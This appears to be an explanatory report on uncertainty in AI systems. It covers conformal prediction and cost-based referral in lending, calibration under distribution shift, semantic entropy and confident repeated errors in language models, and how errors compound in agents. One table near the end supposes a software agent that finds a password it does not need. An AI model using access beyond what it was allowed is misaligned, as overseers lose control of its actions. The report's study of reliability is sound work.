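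2. It gives each loan a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A loan that defaulted after a 4% prediction scores 0.96.
3. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and finds the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, where *n* is the number of loans and *α* is the acceptable error rate. With 999 loans and an *α* of 10%, this is the 900th score. Suppose it is 0.8.
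4. For a new applicant, it includes every outcome that would score 0.8 or less, which means every outcome with a predicted probability of at least 20%.

An applicant with a 4% predicted chance of default gets a set containing only "repay". One with 30% gets both outcomes, and one with 85% gets only "default". If the cut-off score were below 0.5, an applicant close to 50% would get an empty set.

The set contains the true outcome with a probability of at least 1 − *α* and, if no scores tie, at most 1 − *α* + 1/(*n* + 1). Here, the probability is between 90% and 90.1%. This guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning the 999 old loans and the new one are equally likely to have come in any order. The new loan's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 900 in 1,000 chance of being among the lowest 900.

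Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) note in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that this works even if the model fits the data very badly. A bad model produces large sets. If the sets for most applicants contain both outcomes, the lender has learned little, even though the sets contain the true outcome as often as intended.

The guarantee is also only an average over all applicants. If 4% of borrowers default, giving everyone the set "repay" is right 96% of the time, which exceeds the 90% target but misses every default. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a variant called Mondrian conformal prediction, which calibrates each outcome separately. This guarantees that "default" appears in the sets of at least 90% of borrowers who default. Separate calibration takes more data. A useful guarantee of 99% needs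 at least 99 past defaults, or about 2,500 loans at a 4% default rate.

### Accept, reject or refer

A lender could accept applicants whose set contains only "repay", reject those whose set contains only "default", and refer everyone else to a loan officer. This rule ignores what each mistake costs. Suppose a default costs £5,000 and turning away a borrower who would have repaid loses £500 of profit. If the lender can only accept or reject, and *p* is the applicant's chance of default, accepting costs £5,000*p* on average and rejecting costs £500(1 − *p*). The lender should therefore accept anyone whose chance of default is below 1 in 11, or about 9.1%.

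Now suppose a loan officer can review a case for £60, but accepts half of the applicants who would default and rejects a tenth of those who would repay. Referring an applicant whose probability of default is *p* then has an expected cost, in pounds, of 60 + 2,500*p* + 50(1 − *p*). The lender minimises its expected cost by accepting applicants when *p* is below about 4.3%, referring them when it is between 4.3% and 13.2%, and rejecting the rest.

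| Chance of default | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting | Cost of referring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | **£200** | £480 | £208 |
| 10% | £500 | £450 | **£355** |
| 20% | £1,000 | **£400** | £600 |

If a review cost more than about £182, it would never be worth referring anyone. Researchers call a rule for referring cases a "reject option", meaning that the case is left undecided by the model, not that the lender rejects the applicant. The idea goes back at least to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) cites.

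The rule uses only the average predicted probability, so it treats two applicants the same if two models both give 10% for the first but give 2% and 18% for the second. Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty helps the lender decide whether to investigate further. Suppose a check of the second applicant's bank records would show which model is right. The lender would then accept at 2%, for an expected cost of £100, or reject at 18%, for £410. The average is £255, compared with £355 for an ordinary referral, so the check is worth buying if it costs less than £100. Learning which model is right would not change the decision for the first applicant, because both models give 10%.

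All of this depends on the probabilities being calibrated when the lender makes the decision, and its evidence of calibration comes from the past.

### When conditions change

Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, trained three kinds of model on about 135,000 loans that the US company LendingClub made in 2013 and tested them on about 293,000 loans from 2016. The models ranked borrowers about as well as before, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.66, which is modest in either year. But the default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%, and the ECE was between 0.07 and 0.08, about the size of that rise. A lender that monitored only the ranking would have missed this calibration error. If everyone's odds of default rose by the same factor as the overall odds, an applicant with a score of 4% had a true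 risk of about 6%, which would call for a referral under the cost rule above.

Shifting all the predictions to match the 2016 default rate cut the ECE to between 0.005 and 0.03. Shoeibi and colleagues could do this because they already had the 2016 outcomes, whereas a lender in 2016 would have had to wait for them or guess. Even a lender that knows the new rate may have to choose among several ways of adjusting individual probabilities to match it, as Tasche (2025) explains in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*. It is also unclear how much borrowers changed, because the dataset may include early defaults from 2016 but leaves out loans that borrowers were still repaying.

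*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) describes a larger experiment that tested whether better methods would still work when the data changed. The researchers trained neural networks on ordinary photographs and tested them on copies, each distorted in one of 16 ways, such as blurring, at one of five strengths. They also used 37 million records of whether people clicked on online adverts. These records are more like loan applications, with 13 numerical and 26 categorical entries each, and the researchers replaced categorical entries at random to imitate a change in the data. The table gives the ECE across the altered versions of each dataset. A quarter of the versions had an ECE above the upper quartile.

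| Method | Photographs, median | Photographs, upper quartile | Ad clicks, median | Ad clicks, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| With temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

The ensemble did best on the photographs, although its errors also grew with the distortion. On the ad clicks, temperature scaling made the network's calibration worse. The ensemble's expected calibration error there was no better than a single network's, although it ranked the cases better at most levels of change. Ovadia and colleagues recommended ensembles overall, but the evidence for them is weaker on the kind of data that lenders use.

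More recent methods also become less reliable when conditions differ from the training data. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods that predict a quantity with a 95% interval, using seven engineering datasets. In one test, models of a power plant's output were trained on cooler hours and tested on hours hotter than any in the training data. When conditions matched the training data, the conformal methods' intervals contained the true value at least 94.6% of the time on every dataset. Under the most severe changes, the intervals from the 11 methods that always gave one contained the true value on average 40% to 75% of the time, depending on the method.

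The twelfth method gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new one, and gives no interval when there are too few similar cases. Under the severe changes, it gave no interval 85% of the time. The intervals it did give were mostly reliable, but on a concrete-strength dataset they contained the true value only 67% of the time.

Some of these failures occur because models based on decision trees, including two of the three kinds that Shoeibi and colleagues tested, give a constant prediction beyond the range of their training data. Lawal and colleagues trained such models on buildings with up to 25% glazing. For buildings with 40%, two of the models still predicted the heating load they had learned at 25%, an average of 22.8 kWh/m<sup>2</sup>, when the real figure was 25.4. Similarly, if interest rates rose above any in a lender's records, a tree-based credit model would treat them like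 the highest past rate. Deep ensembles gave wider intervals where their errors were larger, but these were still too narrow, containing the true value only 60% of the time.

According to *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025), the coverage a conformal method can lose is at most twice the weighted average of the total variation distance between the old cases and the new one. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the default rate rose from 15.6% to 23.3% and nothing else about defaulters or other borrowers changed, the distance would be 0.077. A 90% guarantee would then fall to about 75%, though actual coverage could be higher. A change in the data can also raise coverage. In a simulation in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), coverage rose from 90% to 94.6% because the new cases were easier to predict.

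Exchangeability can also fail when nothing has changed over time. Lawal and colleagues used jet engine records with many measurements per engine. When the same engines appeared in both the training and the calibration data, coverage for new engines fell by 1 to 6 percentage points, because the model had already learned the calibration engines' peculiarities. A lender with several loans per customer would face the same problem, and should keep all of a customer's loans in either the training or the calibration data.

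### Rare events, missing outcomes and shared mistakes

Average measures of calibration can miss large errors about rare events. Suppose one loan application in 1,000 is fraudulent and a model gives every application a probability of 1 in 10,000. The model understates the risk tenfold, but its ECE is only 0.0009. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, would improve by less than one millionth if the model gave the right figure. In 100,000 applications, comparing predicted and actual counts makes the error obvious, because the model predicts 10 frauds and there are about 100. In 5,000 applications, the lender should expect five frauds, but anything from one to ten would be unsurprising.

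A lender's own decisions also limit what it can learn. It finds out whether accepted applicants repay, but never whether rejected applicants would have. If it rejects a whole group because its model wrongly gives them a 20% risk of default, it collects no evidence of the mistake. Calibration measured on accepted loans may still look excellent. Reject inference methods try to estimate the missing outcomes, but they require assumptions about the rejected applicants.

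A more direct solution is to accept a random sample of those applicants. With the costs above, if the 20% figure is right, each loan costs £600 more than a rejection, so a trial of 200 loans costs £120,000. If the applicants' real risk is 5%, the lender loses an average of £225 on each one it continues to reject. Decisions can also influence outcomes. Charging a borrower a higher interest rate because of a poor score may make them more likely to default.

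The models in an ensemble can also agree closely and all be wrong. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025) notes that the members of a deep ensemble differ only in their random starting values and in chance events during training. They share their data, inputs and basic design, so they can all make the same mistake. *Accurate Uncertainty Estimation and Decomposition in Ensemble Learning* (2019) therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a parametric part, about the values inside a model, and a structural part, about the model's form. Disagreement within a deep ensemble mostly reflects the parametric part.

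Suppose that half of a lender's applicants have permanent jobs and a 2% risk of default, while the other half have casual work and an 18% risk. If the application form doesn't ask about work and no other answer indicates it, every model will predict a 10% risk for every applicant. The predictions will be calibrated, the mutual information will be close to zero, and all the uncertainty will appear to be aleatoric. Adding a question about work would separate the two groups, but a million more records from the same form would only bring the models' predictions closer together. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention for this reason.

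## Uncertainty in generative models and agents

A credit model has only two possible answers, whereas a language model, a generative model for text, can reply to any request with any string of words. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a reply of 60 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, has a probability of about 0.2%. This is the chance that the model would write exactly those words, and it has little to do with whether they are true.

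The right answer is also harder to establish. Two good summaries of the same report may share few sentences, so there is no single correct one. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that measuring calibration on such tasks requires a rule for marking replies as right or wrong, and that the choice of rule strongly affects the results. People can mark the replies, or software can compare each one with a reference answer. Researchers often use another language model, which may share the first one's mistakes. For a forecast or an open scientific question, nobody can mark the answer when the user receives it.

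### Wording, meaning, request and facts

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Georgia ten times. If the replies switch between "Atlanta" and "It's Atlanta", the uncertainty is only about wording and is harmless. Switching between Atlanta and Savannah shows uncertainty about meaning, and at least some of those replies are wrong.

Replies that switch between Atlanta and Tbilisi also differ in meaning, but in this case the question is ambiguous, because Georgia is both a US state and a country. Finally, the model might reply "Savannah" all ten times. These replies show no uncertainty, yet the answer is wrong for both places, and a user who doesn't know the facts can't discover the error by asking again.

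Unclear requests are common. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, cite a count in which 56% of the test questions in a collection of real Google queries were ambiguous. For example, the release date of the first Harry Potter film depends on the country. The task itself can be unclear too. Someone who pastes a contract into a chat window without instructions may want a summary or a translation. Kirchhof and colleagues write the probability of a reply *y* to a text *x* as an average over the possible tasks *t*, shown here as a sum:

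*P*(*y* | *x*) = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *P*(*y* | *t*) × *P*(*t* | *x*)

If a generative model given a contract summarises it 60% of the time and translates it 40% of the time, a user who wants a summary gets a translation in 40% of cases, even if the model does both tasks perfectly. A credit model doesn't have this problem because its developers fix the task before training.

### Semantic entropy

Entropy over exact wordings is misleadingly high when a model can express one answer in many ways. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested on question answering, measures uncertainty about meaning instead. The method has four steps:

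1. Ask the model the same question several times, letting the software pick tokens at random. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers for most of their tests.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. A language model makes this judgement.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescale the totals to sum to 1. If the developer doesn't reveal token probabilities, use each group's share of the answers.
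4. Compute the entropy over the groups, −Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *p*<sub>*c*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>*c*</sub>, where *p*<sub>*c*</sub> is the probability of group *c*.

Suppose the ten answers all have different wordings. If each counts as a separate answer with a probability of 10%, their entropy is log<sub>2</sub> 10, or 3.32 bits. If eight mean Atlanta and two mean Savannah, the semantic entropy is 0.72 bits. If all ten mean Atlanta, it is zero.

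Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with other measures on 30 combinations of models and question sets, using AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over wordings. For longer texts, they had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split these into 150 factual claims. They then generated questions that each claim would answer, and asked GPT-4 each question three times. Regenerating the biographies would not have worked, because a new version might cover someone's family where the old one covered their career.

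Grouping by meaning can go wrong. In one test, some answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998. The method put them in separate groups, so a correct answer looked uncertain.

Semantic entropy also depends on how the analyst draws the samples. In an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a small model answered "D" to a multiple-choice question with a token entropy of 0.000 bits. Five samples then gave D, A, B, D and C, for a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits. With token entropy that low, the model would nearly always repeat "D" under identical conditions, so the samples presumably came from different settings or a different prompt.

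### Errors that a model repeats

Semantic entropy measures disagreement between answers, so it misses an error the model makes every time. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and claim to detect only "confabulations", wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. A model that has learned a popular misconception from its training data will repeat it, so the semantic entropy will be close to zero.

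*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun et al., 2025) tested whether semantic entropy can detect errors that a model repeats consistently. The study collected questions on which a model's most probable answer was wrong and 15 random samples all had the same meaning as that answer. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy separated these errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54, about the level of random guessing or worse. For errors that varied between samples, the AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92. It can fall below 0.5 for the repeated errors because they vary less than many correct answers do.

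A different model may catch such errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B had repeated one. Kim and colleagues found that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. These findings are compatible because Tan and colleagues also counted questions that the second model got right, and their models could be wrong in many more ways than on Kim and colleagues' questions, which offered a short list of options.

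A small classifier can also be trained to spot a model's errors from that model's internal values. In one test, adding the internal values of a larger model from another company raised the AUROC on repeated errors from 0.83 to 0.88. Training requires many questions with known answers, so such a classifier is easier to build for trivia than for legal advice.

### Confidence and later training

Sampling many answers takes a lot of computation, so developers would prefer to get a confidence figure from a single reply. They can calculate one from the token probabilities or ask the model to state a percentage. Both figures depend on how the developer trained the model. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a large collection of text, then train it further to follow instructions and give replies that people prefer.

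This later training tends to damage calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models on multiple-choice questions before and after it. On average, the ECE of the answer probabilities rose from 0.06 to 0.19, and to 0.22 in the chat format that people normally use with these models. Accuracy still rose by about five percentage points over the same steps.

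Further training can greatly increase the number of wrong answers a model gives with high confidence. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put about 22,000 open-ended factual questions to five pairs of open models, each pair consisting of a base model and its further-trained version. They measured confidence in an answer as the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The base models gave between 38 and 104 wrong answers with at least 95% confidence, while the further-trained models gave between 560 and 2,061, a 10-fold to 35-fold increase within each pair. In one pair, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.017 to 0.264.

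The 35-fold increase overstates the change for someone who relies on confident answers, because confident correct answers became more common too. In that pair, which used Qwen3-8B, wrong answers at 95% confidence or more rose from 50 to 1,768, while correct ones rose from 1,885 to 5,140. The share of confident answers that were wrong rose about tenfold, from 2.6% to 26%, which is still far above the 5% or less implied by the confidence figure. Accuracy also fell by 8 to 11 points in all five pairs, unlike in the multiple-choice tests, so some of the added calibration error comes from more mistakes rather than higher confidence.

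Huang and colleagues found that later training also weakens semantic entropy. Its AUROC fell from 0.78 on the base models to 0.51 on the further-trained ones, because those models repeated most of their confident errors. How far this happens seems to depend on the developer's methods. In *The Alignment Tax*, independent researcher Liu (2026) reports that ten samples all had the same meaning for 28.5% of questions with one further-trained model, but only 0.5% with another. The evidence in these papers comes mainly from open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in the most capable models is uncertain.

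Better prompting does little to reduce confident errors. Huang and colleagues tried five remedies that leave the model unchanged, including asking it to review its own answer. None removed more than about 8% of the confident errors without also losing over 3% of the correct answers. Changing the later training to limit how strongly it could favour one answer over another removed up to 35% of the confident errors.

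A model's stated confidence can also be poorly calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each of the four options in a question as the model's answer and asked for the percentage chance that it was correct. The further-trained models had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.41 and 0.71 in the chat format. Only one option in four is correct, so a model that always replied "95%" would have had an ECE of 0.70. When the researchers presented the same answers as the user's, the stated percentages fell by an average of 18 points and calibration improved. Developers can make this change without retraining the model.

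Developers can also reward a model during training for stating accurate confidence, but its stated confidence may still vary too little with difficulty. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), average stated confidence after such training was only 9.7% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems, although accuracy was 39.1% lower. Even a well-calibrated model can make many avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it writes, as *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) notes.

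Confidence measures can still help to sort answers. In Liu's test on school mathematics problems, one model answered 84.4% correctly overall and 93.2% correctly on the half where its token entropy was lowest.

### Do "aleatoric" and "epistemic" still apply?

If a model asked for the capital of Georgia answers Atlanta half the time and Tbilisi the other half, the semantic entropy is one bit. It is also one bit if the model answers Atlanta half the time and Savannah the other half. It would help to distinguish these cases, because the first calls for asking the user which Georgia they mean, while the second calls for looking up the answer. For traditional models, the usual approach is to split the entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that this split breaks down for language-model agents, a category in which they include chatbots.

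Researchers disagree about what epistemic uncertainty means even in simple cases. Suppose the data leave a lender with two possible models, one certain that an applicant will default and the other certain that the applicant will repay. Some researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the possible models disagree, so they would say it is as high as it can be. Others measure it by how many models remain possible, so they would say it is almost zero, because the data have ruled out all but two. A third group measures how different the applicant is from past cases, so its answer depends on the lender's records.

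The term "aleatoric" has a similar problem. A straight line fitted to curved data leaves errors that a curved model would remove but more data would not. Some researchers call these errors aleatoric and others don't. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty ranked cases in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.8 to 0.999. The example they reproduce comes from image classifiers. These results are stronger evidence against the estimation methods than against the distinction itself.

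Kirchhof and colleagues mainly argue that uncertainty can change between aleatoric and epistemic during a conversation. In the earlier lending example, a missing question about work made reducible uncertainty look aleatoric, but a chatbot can ask its missing question partway through a conversation. Given only the text so far, the uncertainty about which Georgia the user means is irreducible, and therefore aleatoric. It is epistemic if the chatbot can ask, and becomes aleatoric again if the user doesn't reply. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the label depends on what someone intends to do about the uncertainty. They would rather have researchers work on detecting unclear requests, choosing good follow-up questions and explaining in words which answers remain possible and why.

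They concede that the old terms still help developers choose training data. They also accept that a number is better than an explanation when another program has to act on it, since a program can easily compare a number with a limit.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, keep the distinction but make it depend on the means available. They define epistemic uncertainty as whatever an available "experiment" could reduce, where an experiment might be a question to the user or a search. Its size is the expected fall in entropy:

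*I*(*Y*; *C* | *x*) = *H*(*Y* | *x*) − E<sub>*C*</sub>[*H*(*Y* | *x*, *C*)]

Here *x* is the request, *Y* is the answer and *C* is what the experiment reveals. The table applies this to three questions whose answers split evenly between two possibilities, so each has one bit of entropy. The second question uses an example from Farquhar and colleagues, in which a model switched between two answers about a cancer drug.

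| Question | Sampled answers | Removed by asking the user | Removed by looking it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Georgia? | Atlanta or Tbilisi | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Which mutation does sotorasib target? | G12C or G12D | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Will this fair coin land heads? | Yes or no | 0 bits | 0 bits |

This answers the objection about conversation, because the label changes only when the available means change. It doesn't help when the model repeats an error. If every sampled answer is "Savannah", the entropy is already zero, so no experiment appears worth running.

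The survey by Liu and colleagues sorts uncertainty by whether it enters through the input, the reasoning, the model's parameters or the prediction. It classifies the uncertainty from an ambiguous request as aleatoric, on the grounds that even a perfect model couldn't resolve it. Under the definition used by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, the same uncertainty is epistemic whenever the model can ask for clarification.

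Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, call the two-way split "too crude" and trace uncertainty to the input, the parameters, the token probabilities and decoding, the procedure for picking tokens. Decoding fits neither of the old categories well, because an operator can remove its randomness by always taking the most probable token, which makes the answers identical but no more accurate. Ou and colleagues tested 21 measures of uncertainty on trivia, mathematics and programming. Measures of agreement between samples did best overall, but how well a measure worked depended on the task and on whether the model wrote out its reasoning.

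For an organisation that uses a model, finding a remedy for uncertainty matters more than classifying it. If a company finds that most of its chatbot's errors come from unclear requests, it should have the chatbot ask follow-up questions, however it classifies the uncertainty.

### Getting an answer right every time

A single accuracy figure does not show how a model's errors are spread. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 simple problems, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The problems came in 136 groups of four close variants. They ran each problem six times and estimated how often a model would get all four variants right on four tries each, for 16 correct answers in a row.

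The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the problems correctly on a single try. When all 16 answers had to be right, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The stricter test also widened the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right.

If each try had an independent 97% chance of success, only 61% of groups would have had all 16 answers correct. The actual average was higher because a model's errors cluster on particular problems. The clearest case is GPT-6.2 Astra, which answered 97.8% of problems correctly on one try and would have got only 97.9% right at least once in four tries, because it repeated nearly all its errors. Across all 18 models, repeated errors explained roughly half of the shortfall, and answers that varied between tries explained the rest.

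A model that failed one variant was only slightly more likely to fail the others. An organisation that checks a model on one version of a task therefore learns less than it might expect about how the model performs on slightly different versions. Using a second model does not always help, because many models can fail the same variant, as 15 of the 18 did in one group.

The researchers kept only problems that at least one earlier model had failed, so the results do not show how often models fail on ordinary requests. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so the figures may be too pessimistic for text-only work. People answered 90.8% of the original problems correctly on a single attempt without tools, but they were not tested on repeated attempts or on the variants.

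### How errors build up in agents

One bad step can spoil an agent's whole task. If each step has an independent chance *e* of going wrong and nothing corrects the errors, the chance that all *n* steps go right is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 99% reliability per step, an agent completes a 100-step task without error only 37% of the time, compared with 90% of the time at 99.9% reliability. An error rate that seems negligible in a chatbot can make an agent too unreliable for long tasks.

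Independence matters here as well. Suppose the error rate per step is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1.8% for any given task. The average is still 1%, but the chance of completing 100 steps is 82% for the easier tasks and 16% for the harder ones, an average of 49%. When errors cluster in some tasks, more of the other tasks succeed. Clustering also makes retries less useful, because a task that fails once will probably fail again.

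Checks can change these figures a lot. Suppose a check catches a share *c* of wrong steps and never rejects a correct one, and the agent repeats any step that fails the check. The chance that a step ends up wrong is then

*e*(1 − *c*)/(1 − *ec*)

If the error rate per step, *e*, is 1% and the check catches 90% of errors, about 0.1% of steps end up wrong, and the chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to 90%. This assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of success. If the agent repeats half of its errors when it tries again, a check that reruns the same model and compares the results can catch at most the other half. Even if it catches and corrects all of those, 0.5% of steps still go wrong and only 61% of 100-step tasks succeed. A check that uses other evidence, such as running the agent's code, can also find some of the repeated errors.

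Checking work during a task usually takes fewer steps overall than checking only at the end. For example, assume that each step of a 100-step task has an independent 1% chance of error, and that the agent can detect any error with a perfect test. An agent that tests only after all 100 steps, and starts again after each failure, needs about 273 steps on average to finish. If it tests after every ten steps and repeats only the latest ten if they contain an error, it needs about 111.

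Some errors may be detectable even earlier. Grünefeld and colleagues tracked how uncertainty changed as five small models wrote out their reasoning on school mathematics problems. Using only the first 300 tokens, they could predict with an AUROC of up to 0.80 whether the final answer would be correct. A developer could use this signal to stop a bad attempt and start again. On logic puzzles, however, the predictions were little better than chance for some of the models.

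Recovery works only if the agent can undo the step. An agent can rewrite a faulty paragraph, but it can't take back a payment or an email that someone has already read. Steps like these need to be checked before the agent takes them. The completion rate also doesn't measure how bad the failures are. If an agent stops and asks for help, the organisation loses some time, whereas a wrong result that looks finished may go straight to a customer.

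Agents can reduce uncertainty by searching for a fact or testing a program before relying on it, which a simple chatbot cannot do. But each of these actions is another step that can fail. Kelly and colleagues cite research showing that the most capable models still often fail to complete long workflows, and that on various tests agents' consistency has improved more slowly than their average accuracy.

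### Traditional models, generative models and agents compared

The table describes typical cases. A generative model that only sorts emails into two folders can be tested much like a traditional model. An agent with few tools and a narrow task is easier to assess than one that can use a whole computer.

| | Traditional model | Generative model | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of outputs | A label, number or score from a fixed range | Any text, image or code | Any sequence of actions its tools allow |
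| Known outcomes | Often available later, but not for rejected cases | Available for some questions; many tasks have several good answers | The final result may be checkable, but side effects and single steps often aren't |
| Available measures | Calibration error, AUROC, disagreement within an ensemble | Token probabilities, semantic entropy, stated confidence, consistency over repeated tries | Completion rate, consistency over repeated runs, errors caught and undone |
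| Guarantees | Conformal prediction, if new cases resemble old ones | Similar guarantees for a fixed task with checkable answers; none for open-ended use | No general statistical guarantee; permissions can limit what it is able to do |
| Main unknowns | Changes in conditions, missing inputs, rare events | What the user meant, errors the model repeats, uses nobody planned | How errors combine, which actions can't be undone, how other people and systems respond |

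## Does uncertainty rise as AI systems grow more capable?

People often claim that AI systems become both riskier and less certain as they become more capable. As an argument, the claim has four premises:

1. More capable systems can behave in more ways, and people use them for more things.
2. Tests then cover a smaller share of what the systems may do.
3. Developers and users therefore know less about the harm the systems may cause.
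4. The worst harm that the systems could cause also grows.

The conclusion that uncertainty and risk rise together covers at least four kinds of uncertainty, which need not move in the same direction. The table illustrates them with an agent that writes software.

| Uncertainty about | Example |
|---|---|
| A single answer | Will this bug fix work, and does the agent's stated confidence mean anything? |
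| Ability | What is the hardest program the agent could write? |
| Behaviour in untested conditions | What will the agent do if it finds a password that it doesn't need? |
| Effects on society | What will happen to software companies, and to hackers, when everyone has such an agent? |

### Single answers

On a fixed set of questions, larger models make fewer mistakes, and their confidence is usually closer to their accuracy. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) asked 11 open models to answer two sets of multiple-choice questions and state their confidence. One set tested school science, and the other offered common misconceptions as wrong answers. The table gives the results for four models from the Qwen2.5 family.

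| Parameters | Science: accuracy | Science: ECE | Misconceptions: accuracy | Misconceptions: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | 22.4% | 0.631 |
| 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | 59.0% | 0.389 |
| 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.043 | 69.2% | 0.211 |
| 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 78.5% | 0.129 |

Calibration improved because accuracy rose towards the models' stated confidence, which hardly changed. Every model's median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% on both sets. The larger models were right more often, but their confidence was still a poor guide to which answers were wrong. Another model, Gemma 3 12B, answered 89.2% of the science questions correctly, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only about as well as guessing (AUROC 0.51).

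If confidence stays the same while questions get harder, overconfidence should return. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) found this pattern in 11 popular models, which on average stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The models were overconfident on hard logic questions and mostly underconfident on easy science questions. To vary difficulty alone, the researchers asked the models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to state the chance that the guess would be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. They checked the stated chances against US life tables. For the one-year range, the average stated chance was 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%.

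Models marketed as reasoning models were much better calibrated on this task, with an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for ordinary chat models. When the task became 10 percentage points harder, the reasoning models' overconfidence rose by about 1.7 points and the chat models' by about 7.3. So some models do adjust their confidence to a task's difficulty, and the improvement does not come only from accuracy rising to match confidence.

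Larger models also know more facts. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that recall improved by a roughly constant amount each time model size grew by the same factor, across 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimated the gain at about 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. But it also found that the balance between wrong answers and refusals was a stable characteristic of each developer's models. A model's behavior when it doesn't know something seems to depend more on its developer's training than on its size.

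A test from the company Artificial Analysis shows both effects. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which has 6,000 difficult factual questions that models are told to answer only if they are confident. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. The table follows the most accurate model over about a year, using that paper and the company's later results pages, *AA-Omniscience* and *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The shares of wrong answers and the later hallucination rates are calculated from the published scores.

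| Date | Most accurate model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5 (tied with Grok 4) | 39% | 49% | 81% | Jackson and colleagues |
| About April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 86% | Artificial Analysis |
| About September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% | Artificial Analysis |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% | Artificial Analysis |

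The last row probably understates the progress, because the company had by then removed questions that had become too easy. Wrong answers fell by three quarters, mainly because the models answered more questions correctly. When Claude Fable 5.2 did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer, rather than declining to answer, more than half the time. The lowest hallucination rates in December were 4%, for two versions of Gemini 4, and 8%, for a model with only 1.7 billion parameters. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge, since a model that refused every question would score zero.

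The errors that remain may be harder to notice. *KGHaluBench* (2026) distinguished replies that showed no grasp of their subject from replies that got its details wrong. The rate of the first kind fell from 54.75% in models with 8–32 billion parameters to 11.91% in larger commercial models, while the rate of the second fell by only about 25%. Readers are more likely to miss a wrong date in an otherwise accurate biography than a biography of the wrong person.

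Calibration over long texts has improved very slowly. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compared base models' uncertainty when generating text with their average surprise at real text. The two match in a calibrated model, but these models' uncertainty was much higher, and the gap widened as the generated text got longer. On the paper's trend, ten times as much training data would cut the gap by only about 20%.

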